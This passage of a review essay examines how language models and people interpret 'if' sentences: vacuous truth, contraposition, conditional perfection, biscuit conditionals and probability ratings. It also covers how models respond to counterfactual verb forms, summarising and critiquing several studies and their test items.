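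Of the rules tested in the first experiment, only the possible-worlds account fitted the overall pattern for indicatives. However, it had an advantage, because its predictions depended on which photo each person said the sentence was about, while the truth table and de Finetti's account made the same prediction for everyone. The sentences were also strange, since they involved supposing that a kitchen was a station. The results are therefore better evidence against the truth table and "void" as descriptions of most people than for Stalnaker's account in particular. They also show that a few people do answer by the truth table, so a model that does so answers as some people do.

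### From "not-A" to "if A, B"

Ozeki and colleagues tested language models directly on the inference from "not-A" to "if A, B". For each of their ten inference patterns, they wrote or collected a few examples, had Gemini 3 Flash produce more, and had annotators with expertise in logic choose 20. In one example of the "not-A" inference, the premise is that 2 + 2 does not equal 5, and the conclusion is that if it does, there is a blue car outside. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined" when asked whether the conclusion follows.

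Textbook logic says "yes". Ozeki and colleagues take "no" to be the everyday answer.

| Models | "No" to vacuous truth |
|---|---|
| Four reasoning models | 1.3% |
| Three non-reasoning models, step by step | 40.0% |
| The same three, answering immediately | 30.0% |

The reasoning models rarely chose "undetermined", so they accepted almost every vacuous conditional. Given the 30% average for "no" and the reported spread of 42.4 points, one of the three models must have answered "no" 90% of the time and the other two never. The scores over all the patterns show that Qwen3 was the one that answered "no". Olmo 3.1 often answered "undetermined", but Llama 3.3 hardly ever did, so Llama must have accepted nearly all the vacuous conditionals without any reasoning.

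Two of the reasoning models allow a better comparison because each has a non-reasoning counterpart trained from the same base model. The published scores for these pairs combine vacuous truth with Ross's paradox, the inference from "you ought to recycle the bottle" to "you ought to recycle the bottle or incinerate it at home". Textbook logic also allows this inference, but people find it unacceptable. The Qwen3 reasoning model gave the everyday answer to 2.5% of the combined questions, while its counterpart gave it to 66.7% when reasoning step by step. The figures for Olmo 3.1 were 22.5% and 42.5%.

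The reasoning models usually refused to infer "it might not be raining" from "it might be raining", which people accept in conversation but textbook logic doesn't allow. Neither this inference nor Ross's paradox contains an "if", so the models seem to prefer textbook answers in general. Their acceptance of vacuous truth may therefore be little evidence of how they treat "if" in particular.

In one example, a Qwen3 reasoning model is asked whether "If the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece" follows from the fact that the tower isn't in London. Its reasoning trace calls this a case of vacuous truth because the antecedent is false. After some hesitation, the trace rewrites "if P, Q" as "not-P or Q", which is true because not-P is true, and the model answers "yes". A model that consistently applied conditional probability would have no reason to write this. But this is one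 example, and traces are hard to classify. Two annotators labelled 34 traces from this model as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined, with low agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

Without the trace, the published examples would also be poor tests. Socrates was born in Greece wherever the Eiffel Tower is, so the conclusion about him is highly probable on the indicative reading. A model could have answered "yes" because it classified the conclusion as true.

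The arithmetic example is flawed because its antecedent is impossible. If A is true in no possible world, then B holds trivially in all the A-worlds, so "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside" is also true on strict implication and on David Lewis's analysis of counterfactuals. A better item would have an antecedent that is false but possible, and a consequent that is clearly false if we suppose the antecedent. For example, a model could be asked whether "the Eiffel Tower is not in London" entails "if the Eiffel Tower is in London, it is in Spain". This inference is valid only if the conditional is material.

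The "everyday" labels also need checking. They come from the literature in logic, philosophy and linguistics, and Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet compared the individual items with human judgments.

### Can instructions change the answer?

In a second experiment, the models received extra instructions, either to consider what people would naturally infer (the everyday version) or to use strict formal logic and ignore conversational interpretations (the formal version). Each score in the table is the proportion of textbook answers minus the proportion of everyday answers, over the six patterns where the two differ. A score of 1 means every answer was the textbook one, and −1 means every answer was the everyday one. The non-reasoning models answered immediately in the first column and reasoned step by step in the other two.

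| Model | No extra instruction | Everyday | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Olmo 3.1 (reasoning) | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 (reasoning) | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.29 | −0.51 | −0.13 |
| Olmo 3.1 | −0.14 | −0.37 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 | −0.45 | −0.65 | 0.95 |

When told to give textbook answers, most models gave almost no other kind, but none followed the instruction to give everyday answers as closely. The two gpt-oss models still split about evenly between textbook and everyday answers under that instruction. Asking the models to decide which kind of reasoning was appropriate had mixed effects, with scores from 0.60 for gpt-oss-20b to −0.48 for the Olmo reasoning model.

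Only one of the six patterns contains "if", so these scores can't show how much the answers about vacuous truth changed. But a model whose answers change this much after a sentence or two of instruction can probably apply more than one rule, and the question helps determine which one it uses.

### The lawn and the pizza

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) also used false antecedents, but asked about the consequent instead of the conditional. It compared 313 people with 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, and tested the models in October and November 2025.

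In one item, Mary said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. Someone who takes her to mean that he will be paid if and only if he mows the lawn, a reading called conditional perfection, should answer "no".

In another item, John isn't hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". Linguists call this a biscuit conditional, after J. L. Austin's example about biscuits on a sideboard. The pizza is there whether or not John is hungry, so the expected answer is "yes".

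On average, people gave the expected answer to more than 88% of questions like the one about the lawn, but only 57% of those like the one about the pizza. An earlier study by Evcen and Barner found 82% and 58%.

Most of the models fell into two groups. Eight of them, including Llama 3.3, GPT-4o-mini and Kimi K2, apparently treated both kinds of sentence as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 35 of the 36 lawn-type questions but only 6 of the 36 pizza-type ones. Twelve others, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rarely gave the expected answer to either type. Morosi and colleagues conclude that the second group followed the truth table, treating conditionals with false antecedents as vacuously true.

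We can partly infer the second group's answers from their scores. A model that always said "no" would get every lawn question right and every pizza question wrong, and one that always said "yes" would do the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 4 of 36 lawn questions and 1 of 36 pizza questions right. It seems unlikely that it said Paul was paid but there was no pizza, so most of its answers were presumably some version of "we can't tell".

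That is the correct answer on the truth table. If Paul didn't mow the lawn, Mary's conditional is true whether or not he got €50, so we can't infer from it whether he did. But the indicative reading gives the same answer, because a conditional about what happens if Paul mows the lawn doesn't cover the case where he doesn't. Even if Mary had used a counterfactual, "If Paul had mowed the lawn, he would have got €50", he might still have earned the money in some other way. All three readings leave the question open unless the listener strengthens the conditional. The result therefore shows that these models didn't perfect Mary's conditional. It doesn't show whether they read it materially, and they weren't asked whether it was true.

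It is also unclear how many of the "no" answers reflect perfection, because "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€?" can mean either "did he get it?" or "does what she says establish that he did?" Someone who hears the second question can answer "no" without believing that Paul went unpaid. This reading would also explain why some models say "no" about the pizza, and perhaps why some people did. The problem is worse for models because the researchers sorted their answers only into true and false, while they sorted people's typed answers into true, false and undetermined. Evcen and Barner found similar results with a different method, which gives some reason to trust the human figures.

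### Why accept vacuous truth and reject contraposition?

A model that follows the truth table should accept both contraposition and vacuous truth. But the models in Holliday and Mandelkern's study largely rejected contraposition, while Ozeki and colleagues' reasoning models accepted almost every vacuous conditional. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two papers tested no models in common.

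The simplest explanation is that the models are different. Holliday and Mandelkern's paper covers chat models from 2023 and 2024. Reasoning models are trained heavily on mathematics and formal problems, which could make them more inclined to use the truth table, and the two pairs with a common base support this. Holliday and Mandelkern's online repository also includes data from o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. If o1 accepted even the absurd conclusion about rain, that would further support this explanation.

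But reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.3 accepted nearly all the vacuous conditionals without it. Morosi and colleagues also found no effect of reasoning training on their models' accuracy. That comparison is weak, though, because it includes the control questions and counts GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary chat model, as a reasoning model.

A single model may also use different rules for different questions. The best evidence is Llama 3.3, which was tested in two of the studies. It accepted "if A, B" on the basis of "not-A", as the truth table requires, but answered the lawn questions as if "if" meant "if and only if". On that reading, the inference from "not-A" is invalid, because the fact that Paul didn't mow the lawn doesn't show that he gets €50 if and only if he mows it. Unless Llama's "no" about the money only meant "that doesn't follow", it used one rule for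 an exercise that looked like a logic problem and another for a story about mowing a lawn.

Extra computation may make a model more likely to use a formal rule. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026) asked models to judge inferences under different systems of modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". In one system, K, there may be no possible worlds to check, in which case anything is "necessarily" true. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Flash missed this when it answered immediately, but with its reasoning mode on, it noticed that the premise could be vacuously true and answered correctly. The task specified which logic to use, so this example doesn't show that the model would apply vacuous truth unprompted.

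The wording of the questions may also have contributed. Holliday and Mandelkern asked whether we "can infer" the conclusion and allowed only "yes" or "no". Ozeki and colleagues asked whether it "follows" and also allowed "undetermined". If a conclusion neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it, some models might answer "undetermined" where Ozeki and colleagues expect "no". This could explain some of Olmo's answers, but not those of the reasoning models, which answered "yes".

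Finally, the conclusions differed. "If it's raining hard, it's not raining" is plainly false, while the blue-car conditional is merely pointless. Models react to pointless conditionals in some tasks. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) had versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 rate how acceptable conditionals were, and found that the ratings depended partly on whether the antecedent was relevant to the consequent. But rating a conditional's acceptability is different from judging whether it follows, so a model could give the blue-car conditional a low rating and still answer that it follows.

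A single pair of questions would help to separate these explanations:

1. If it's raining, it's not raining hard. Does it follow that if it's raining hard, it's not raining?
2. It's not raining hard. Does it follow that if it's raining hard, it's not raining?

The first is contraposition and the second is vacuous truth, but they have the same conclusion. Their premises are also equivalent on the truth table, since both are false only when it's raining hard. A model that applied the truth table consistently would answer "yes" to both. If a model answered "no" to both but accepted the vacuous conditional about the car, the absurdity of the conclusion would probably explain the difference. If it rejected contraposition and accepted vacuous truth, neither the conclusion nor a consistent material reading could explain the contrast. It might have recognised a textbook rule in one question and not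 in the other. Running the pair on the same model with and without reasoning, and with both "infer" and "follow", would test the remaining explanations.

### Is the bet won, lost or void?

An experimenter could also avoid the vocabulary of logic by asking models to settle bets. Suppose someone bets €10 that a coin will land heads if it is flipped, but nobody flips it. On the material reading, the conditional is true, so the bettor wins. On the indicative reading, the bet is void. On the counterfactual reading, the result depends on how the coin would have landed, which nobody knows.

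One person bets that a coin will land heads if it is flipped. Another bets that either the coin won't be flipped or it will land heads. The coin is never flipped, so the second bet is won. A model that labels both bets as won treats "if A, B" like "not-A or B", whereas a model that labels the first as void and the second as won distinguishes between them.

Bets have their own conventions, which weakens this test. Bookmakers refund bets on events that don't take place, and a model may have learned this without applying the same rule to "if" elsewhere. Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues note that betting experiments with people produce more support for "void" than tasks that ask for truth values. The experimenter should also ask whether the prediction "if the coin is flipped, it will land heads" turned out true, false or neither. If a model answers "void" about the bet and "true" about the prediction,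 it is probably following betting conventions.

A model that never calls a conditional "neither" may just tend to avoid that word. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tested seven small open-weight models on sentences about groups, such as "the doors are open" when only some of them are. Many linguists regard both this sentence and its negation as neither true nor false. With the basic prompt, the models gave that answer for both sentences at most 15% of the time. A question about bets can offer "void" as a more familiar alternative.

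Two changes could also make Mary's promise a better test. In the new version, the lawn has not been mowed but Paul got €50 for cleaning the car, and the question is whether what Mary said about the lawn was true. Her statement was true according to the truth table, and neither true nor false according to de Finetti's account. Someone who took her to mean "if and only if" should say it was false, because Paul was paid without mowing the lawn. Someone who evaluates her promise as a counterfactual should ask whether she would have paid Paul for mowing the lawn, which can't be determined from the story.

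## Does a model's confidence in "if A, then B" follow the material or the conditional probability?

People who hear "if A, B" often don't know whether A is true, so an experimenter can also leave A uncertain and ask how probable "if A, B" is. The material reading predicts the answer P(not-A or B), and the indicative reading predicts P(B given A).

The material probability is P(not-A) + P(A) × P(B given A). Subtracting P(B given A) from it leaves P(not-A) × (1 − P(B given A)), so

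P(not-A or B) − P(B given A) = P(not-A) × P(not-B given A).

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the material probability is never lower than the conditional probability. It is much higher only when A is unlikely and B is unlikely given A.

Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that Ana will flip a fair coin. "If Ana flips the coin, it will land heads" has a conditional probability of 0.5, but its material probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The gap is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the chance of a flip rises to 0.9, the material probability falls to 0.55 and the gap shrinks to 0.05. If the coin has two heads, the two probabilities are equal however unlikely the flip is. An experimenter who asks only about likely antecedents, or only about conditionals whose consequent is nearly certain given the antecedent, will therefore get similar values for both probabilities.

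Psychologists have used this gap to test how people judge conditionals. *Putting Inferentialism and the Suppositional Theory of Conditionals to the Test* (Skovgaard Olsen, 2017) describes a 2003 experiment by Oberauer and Wilhelm with packs of 2,000 cards, each showing a coloured letter. Participants judged how probable it was that if a card had a certain letter, it was red. The last three columns of the table follow from the card counts.

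| Pack | Letter, red | Letter, not red | Other letter, red | Other letter, not red | Material | Conditional | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 900 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 950 | 950 | 0.995 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Pack 4 has the same probabilities as Ana's coin. Most participants followed the conditional probability, and a minority followed the probability of "A and B". In one 2007 study, 58% of participants followed the conditional probability and 38% followed the probability of "A and B". In another study from that year, the figures were 70% and 18%. People rarely give the material probability in experiments of this kind.

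### Ratings from four language models

In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank asked language models for similar ratings of 144 conditionals from a 2016 study of people. Each conditional was set in one of 12 short contexts. In one context, Nicole has pale, sensitive skin, wants a light tan and is bad at limiting her time in the sun. The antecedent supports the consequent in "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned", undermines it in "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then her skin will continue to be pale", and is irrelevant to it in "If Nicole knows what a computer is, then she will get sunburned".

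The models were two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5, all released in 2024. Each gave ratings from 0 to 100 in three tasks. In one, the model had to suppose that Nicole sunbathes and rate how probable it is that she will get sunburned. This rating is the model's stated P(B given A). In the other two, the model rated the whole conditional for either its probability or its acceptability, meaning how reasonable the information is in context.

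Orth and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the ratings of whole conditionals from the stated P(B given A), the relation between the clauses and the type of rating. A slope of 1 on P(B given A) would mean that the rating rises by one point for each one-point rise in P(B given A). The table gives the results for prompts without worked examples, with average ratings converted back to the 0–100 scale. The last column compares supporting with irrelevant conditionals when P(B given A) is high.

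| | Slope on P(B given A) | Supporting | Irrelevant | Undermining | Supporting minus irrelevant, high P(B given A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.35 | 51 | 13 | 23 | 41 |
| Llama 70B | 0.65 | 54 | 24 | 23 | 5 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.38 | 56 | 28 | 26 | 35 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.21 | 66 | 23 | 29 | 47 |
| People | – | 69 | 25 | 24 | 52 |

Every model rated "if A, then B" higher when it had given B a higher probability assuming A. The slopes are for acceptability ratings of conditionals in which A is irrelevant to B, so they understate Qwen 72B's sensitivity to this probability. Its slope was 0.35 steeper when A supported B and 0.38 steeper when A undermined B. For Llama 70B, the relation between A and B changed the slope by at most 0.06.

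The last column shows that relevance can also influence ratings. Qwen 72B, like people, gave irrelevant conditionals low ratings even when their consequents were probable. Llama 70B mostly didn't, so its average ratings for supporting and irrelevant conditionals differ largely because their conditional probabilities differ. Size doesn't explain this contrast between the models, since each is the larger one in its family.

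The slopes also depended on the prompt. With three worked examples, Llama 70B's slope fell to 0.51 and the model became sensitive to relevance, while Qwen 7B's slope rose from 0.38 to 0.49. All the examples came from one story about buying groceries, and Orth and colleagues suspect that their choice of examples biased the models' ratings.

### Does relevance belong to the meaning of "if"?

A is relevant to B when P(B given A) differs from P(B given not-A). Neither the material nor the conditional probability depends on P(B given not-A), so neither rule predicts that relevance will matter in its own right. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" has a high probability under both rules, yet it sounds odd. Some theorists therefore hold that a conditional is acceptable only if P(B given A) is high and also higher than P(B), as in the evidential accounts described in *Causal Conditionals,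 Tendency Causal Claims and Statistical Relevance*.

Skovgaard-Olsen reports that people's ratings matched P(B given A) well only when A supported B. Zhan and Wang argued in 2025 that this effect might come from extreme cases, with probabilities of 0 or 1. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Comment on: Probabilities of conditionals*, defend the original finding. They object that Zhan and Wang used a statistical model meant for counts of successes and kept only about 31% of the observations in their key analysis. When they reanalysed the 2016 data with models suited to ratings, the effect remained even without the 0s and 1s.

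The effect could still come from something other than "if". Bourlier, Jacquet and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence, not conditional meaning, accounts for the relevance effect*, gave 50 French speakers pairs of clauses joined by "if", joined by "and" or written as separate sentences. Participants chose whether "as a result", "despite this" or neither captured the meaning. When one event was meant to result from the other, they chose "as a result" 87% of the time with either "if" or "and", and 82% of the time with separate sentences. This suggests that readers look for a connection between clauses with or without "if".

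The results varied more when the second clause explained the first, as in "If the vase is broken, someone dropped it". The figures were then 79% for "if", 43% for "and" and 57% for separate sentences. Earlier work in linguistics predicts that "and" fits poorly with explanations. That doesn't account for the gap between "if" and separate sentences, so "if" may contribute something too.

Orth and colleagues tested only conditionals, so a model's low rating for the one about Mark's socks and television could likewise reflect either its treatment of "if" or a general tendency to rate unrelated clauses low. Asking the model to rate the same clauses joined by "and" would help show which.

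### Could the material probability explain the ratings?

We can't tell from the slopes whether a model follows the material or the conditional probability, because the material probability also rises with P(B given A). Its formula multiplies P(B given A) by P(A), so when P(A) is fixed, the slope is P(A). A model that applied the truth table to antecedents with a probability of 0.65 would have a slope of 0.65, the same as Llama 70B's.

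Orth and colleagues didn't include the material probability as a competing predictor, or ask for the probability of A alone in any of their three tasks. But their conditionals are suitable for comparing the material and conditional probabilities, because within each context and relation, the antecedent is likely in half the items and unlikely in the rest, and so is the consequent. The psychologists who wrote the items varied these probabilities to spread out the values of P(B given A), not to study the effect of P(A).

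The published averages allow a rough check of whether the ratings follow the material probability, which is always at least P(not-A). If the likely antecedents had a probability of 80% and the unlikely ones 20%, the material probabilities would average at least 50%. Even if every likely antecedent were certain and every unlikely one were just below 50%, the average would still be over 25%. Llama 70B's average ratings were lower than that, at 24 for irrelevant conditionals and 23 for undermining ones.

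The other models' averages for these conditionals were also low, between 13 and 29. Those models might have started from the material probability and then given lower ratings to conditionals whose clauses didn't fit together. That explanation is less plausible for Llama 70B, whose ratings depended little on relevance, so they are the study's best evidence against the material reading. The check assumes that the model's estimates of which antecedents were likely matched the psychologists' estimates.

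A model that followed Frank Jackson's theory should rate a conditional's probability by the truth table and its acceptability by P(B given A), so its probability ratings should be higher than its acceptability ratings. For an irrelevant conditional with P(A) and P(B given A) both at 0.5, the difference should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 points. Orth and colleagues estimated differences of −6 to 12 points across models and prompts for irrelevant conditionals in the middle of the scale.

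A proper reanalysis would ask each model how probable A is in each context, and then compare conditionals with similar values of P(B given A) but different values of P(A). As P(A) rises, the ratings should

- stay the same if they follow the conditional probability;
- fall if they follow the material probability;
- rise if they follow the probability of "A and B".

Researchers should make the comparison separately for supporting, undermining and irrelevant conditionals, so that relevance doesn't distort it. A cruder comparison could use the existing labels for likely and unlikely antecedents, and would need no new answers from the models.

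Oberauer and Wilhelm's cards would give a cleaner test, because the counts fix every probability. Packs 2 and 4 make a good pair because the material probability rises from 0.55 to 0.95, while the conditional probability stays at 0.5 and the letter is irrelevant to the colour in both. Packs 1 and 4 are less suitable. They have the same material probability and different conditional ones, but relevance differs too. In pack 1, 90% of the cards with the letter are red, compared with 50% of the others, whereas in pack 4 both figures are 50%. A model might treat the counts as a textbook exercise, so the experimenter should also use stories like Nicole's.

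Even a perfect match with P(B given A) would not rule out the counterfactual reading. All 144 conditionals are indicative, and for many of them the two readings would give nearly the same probability. For example, the probability that Nicole burns, given that she sunbathes, is about the same as the probability that she would burn if someone made her sunbathe. The two readings differ in the vase case only because we already know the vase is broken.

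### Which number is the model's probability?

The ratings are numbers that the models wrote in their answers. Orth and colleagues also used next-token probabilities to measure how likely a model was to continue a prompt containing A with the words of B. These probabilities correlated only weakly with the stated values of P(B given A), at 0.08 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Comparing only the rank order raised the correlations to between 0.22 and 0.33. Perplexity, which averages over tokens and so reduces the effect of sentence length, agreed slightly better, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.38 in the expected direction.

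The mismatch arises partly because token probabilities depend on wording. "She will get sunburned" and "Her skin will burn" compete as continuations, although both can be true, and a longer sentence usually has a lower probability than a short one. The weak correlations therefore don't show that the stated ratings are wrong. But those ratings have their own problems, such as clustering around a few numbers, while people's ratings are spread more evenly. Asking the model whether B is true and comparing the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" would avoid some of the wording problems.

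A third method estimates probabilities from a model's activations. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) did this for 12 models with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property off the activations. They estimated the probability of a claim P given another claim x in two ways, using sentences of the form "Given x, P" and "x and P". They then used each set of estimates to score how well a claim held up when combined with others. The two sets of scores ranked claims similarly but differed considerably in size. Changing "x and P" to "P and x" also changed the estimated probabilities.

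With "Given x, P", at most 0.21% of the pairs had estimates that met all the conditions Dies and colleagues' three-valued probability theory places on x, P and the conditional, though the typical adjustment needed was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. A model may have no single value for P(B given A), which is a reason to prefer tests of whether ratings rise or fall with P(A) over tests that need exact values.

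Putting A in the prompt also creates a problem, because the probability of B after a text that asserts A can differ from the probability of B supposing A is true. For example, supposing there is a spare key in the garden, it may be very likely that nobody has mentioned it. But "nobody has mentioned it" is an unlikely continuation of "There is a spare key in the garden", because that sentence mentions the key. Similarly, people tend to write "Ana didn't break it" when someone has accused her, and the accusation may be evidence that she did.

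Orth and colleagues' rating prompt reduces this problem by describing A as "a supposition to treat as true", but their token measure introduces A with only the word "Given". An experimenter could check how much the wording matters by comparing "Suppose there is a spare key in the garden" with "Someone has just told us that there is a spare key in the garden". If a model gives "nobody has mentioned it" the same probability after both, it doesn't distinguish between supposing A and being told A.

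## Do models react to the difference between "if A is" and "if A had been"?

Understanding "If cats were vegetarians, families would feed them …" involves two separate abilities. A reader can follow the contrary-to-fact premise to predict "cabbages", and can tell from "were" and "would" that the writer probably doesn't think cats are vegetarians. A model could predict "cabbages" without registering the verb forms, since "Suppose cats are vegetarians" supports the same prediction. It could also treat those verb forms as a sign that the premise is false without being able to work out what would follow from it.

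A model could have both abilities and still miss the counterfactual reading. In the vase case, it might infer from "if Ana hadn't broken it" that Ana did, suppose that she didn't, and conclude that Ben would have, because somebody must have broken the vase. It would then be keeping the fact that the vase was broken, which the counterfactual reading gives up.

### What "had" tells people about A

People often, but far from always, infer that a counterfactual's antecedent is false. In a 2002 experiment by Thompson and Byrne, 48% of participants took the speaker of a counterfactual to imply that A was false, compared with 2% for an indicative.

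Skovgaard-Olsen and Collins, in *Indicatives, Subjunctives, and the Falsity of the Antecedent*, asked how the form conveys this. It might do so through a presupposition, which is something a sentence takes for granted. Presuppositions usually remain when the sentence becomes a question or a denial: "Did the East German ambassador laugh?" still takes for granted that there is such an ambassador. Or it might do so through a conversational implicature, which a listener works out from the speaker's choice of words and which the speaker can take back. Someone who says she ate "most of the pizza" suggests that she left some, but she can add that in fact she ate it all.

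In the first experiment, 78 people saw pictures of rooms with statements by Dennis, including one that began "If there had been a surfboard in the bedroom". They said whether Dennis believed that there was a surfboard, disbelieved it or did neither. For the plain counterfactual, the most common answer was disbelief, at 46%. When Dennis phrased it as a question, 54% chose "neither", and when he put "possibly" in front, 47% did. If the counterfactual presupposed that there was no surfboard, that inference should have remained after both changes.

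The denials are harder to interpret. "It is not the case that if there had been a surfboard …" raised disbelief to 55%, but about half the participants also chose disbelief after a denied indicative. Some may have thought Dennis was denying that there was a surfboard.

Part of the difference between the two forms may come from the pictures. With the indicatives, a grey box hid the place where the surfboard might be, while with the counterfactuals, participants could see that nothing was there. The comparison between statements and questions doesn't have this problem, because both were shown with the same picture.

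The second experiment, with 93 people, tested whether a speaker can take the suggestion back. Samuel utters the counterfactual about the surfboard and adds that he doesn't mean to suggest he doubts there is one. Louis accuses him of contradicting himself. The median agreement with Louis was 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It was 5 when Samuel tried to take back something he had stated outright, and 3 when he took back an ordinary implicature. The results favour treating the suggestion as an implicature. This also fits Anderson's arsenic example, where the speaker uses "had" while arguing that A is true.

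A model given "If Ana hadn't broken it, Ben would have" may answer that we can't tell whether Ana broke it, as many people would. An experimenter therefore learns more by checking whether the answer changes between "if A is" and "if A had been" than by marking "A is false" as correct.

Two studies looked for that shift in people's brain activity as they read. Kulakova and Nieuwland (2016), in *Pragmatic skills predict online counterfactual comprehension*, measured the N400, an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after a word, which is smaller when the context makes the word easier to anticipate. In the 23 students with usable recordings, "sugar" produced a larger N400 in "If sweets were made out of sugar" than in "If sweets are made out of sugar". The verb made no reliable difference in "If words were/are made out of sugar". "Were" seems to have led readers to expect something untrue,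 so a true ending mildly surprised them.

This didn't show up when 81 other students filled in the last word themselves. They wrote the true word about 30% of the time after "were" and 31% after "are", perhaps because they paid no attention to the verb. Their task is close to what a language model does, so a model trained on human text might give "sugar" the same probability after both verbs, even if it could tell the forms apart in another task.

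German allows a tighter comparison. "Wenn die Würfel gezinkt wären" means "if the dice had been rigged", and "Wenn die Würfel gezinkt waren" means "if the dice were rigged". The verb comes last, and only the umlaut differs. *Marking the counterfactual* (Kulakova, Freunberger and Roehm, 2014) reports that 16 readers' brain responses to the two verbs differed over the front of the head, 450 to 600 milliseconds after the verb appeared. This evidence is weaker, because readers found "wären" more natural and the researchers chose the time window after inspecting the recordings. The researchers argue that the difference in naturalness would have worked against their effect. Even so, a difference in response to the two verbs doesn't show what readers inferred from them.

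Kulakova and colleagues also criticise earlier experiments that compared counterfactuals with sentences beginning with "because". The best-known test of language models uses the same comparison. The two kinds of sentence differ in wording and length before the critical verb, and "because A" states that A is true, which no "if" does. They recommend comparing counterfactuals with indicative conditionals instead.

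### Cats, cabbages and GPT-3

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) adapted sentences from two eye-tracking studies of human readers to test GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet. These models are now obsolete, and all except GPT-3 were the smallest versions available. The study's design is still instructive, though its results are dated.

The first experiment tested whether the models could follow a false premise. The counterfactual version read, "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with …". Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to "cabbages" and "fish". In the real-world version, the first sentence was "Because cats are carnivores, people love them", and the baseline had no first sentence.

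A model could pass this test just by associating "vegetarians" with "cabbages". The second experiment therefore kept the counterfactual sentence but followed it with "In reality, families feed cats with …", which makes "fish" the right answer. The table shows how often each model preferred "cabbages", or the equivalent word, in the larger, computer-generated set of items.

| | "If cats were vegetarians" | "Because cats are carnivores" | No first sentence | "If cats were vegetarians … In reality" |
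|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 29.5% | 31.5% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 14.3% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 26.5% | 47.2% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 15.6% | 36.6% | 58.1% |

Four of the models chose "cabbages" more often after the counterfactual than with no first sentence. But only GPT-3 clearly changed its preference when the text returned to reality. The others seem to have responded mostly to the word "vegetarians". GPT-3 was affected by it too. On the smaller set of items, taken from the human experiments, its preference for the counterfactual word fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

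Li and colleagues also report that models did better with the false premise when they had a firmer grasp of the relevant fact. Their evidence is that, across items, a model's preference for one word over the other in the baseline correlates with its preference after the counterfactual. As they describe it, both preferences are the score for "cabbages" minus the score for "fish". If so, a positive correlation may only mean that a model that leans towards a word without context still leans towards it with context.

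The third experiment comes closest to testing whether models react to the form of the conditional. The animals are now called "pets", so general knowledge doesn't settle what they eat. One version begins, "If the pets were vegetarians, people would love them", and the other, "Because the pets are vegetarians, people love them". Both continue, "In fact, people feed the pets with …". The answer should be "cabbages" after "because" and "fish" after "if … were", where the only clue is that the counterfactual suggests the pets aren't vegetarians. The table shows how often the models preferred "fish" or its equivalent.

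| | Small set: "if … were" | Small set: "because" | Large set: "if … were" | Large set: "because" | Large set: no first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 35.8% | 32.2% | 72.6% |
| GPT-3 | 62.5% | 33.3% | 47.6% | 32.2% | 73.8% |
| BERT | 45.8% | 33.3% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 71.5% |
| RoBERTa | 50.0% | 50.0% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 72.5% |
| MPNet | 37.5% | 33.3% | 41.4% | 32.3% | 68.5% |

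Li and colleagues conclude that only GPT-3 was sensitive to what counterfactual wording implies about the actual world. The percentages suggest that the small set had 24 pairs of sentences, so GPT-3's 29-point gap there amounts to only seven pairs. GPT-3 got both sentences right in 29.2% of pairs, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. But the same figures imply that whenever the wording changed GPT-3's preference, it changed in the right direction. Seven out of seven would be unlikely by chance, so GPT-3 was probably reacting to something in the wording.

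On the large set, the reaction was too weak to offset the effect of the word "vegetarians". With no first sentence, GPT-3 preferred "fish" 73.8% of the time. Adding a sentence that suggests the pets are *not* vegetarians should have raised that figure or left it unchanged, but the figure fell to 47.6%.

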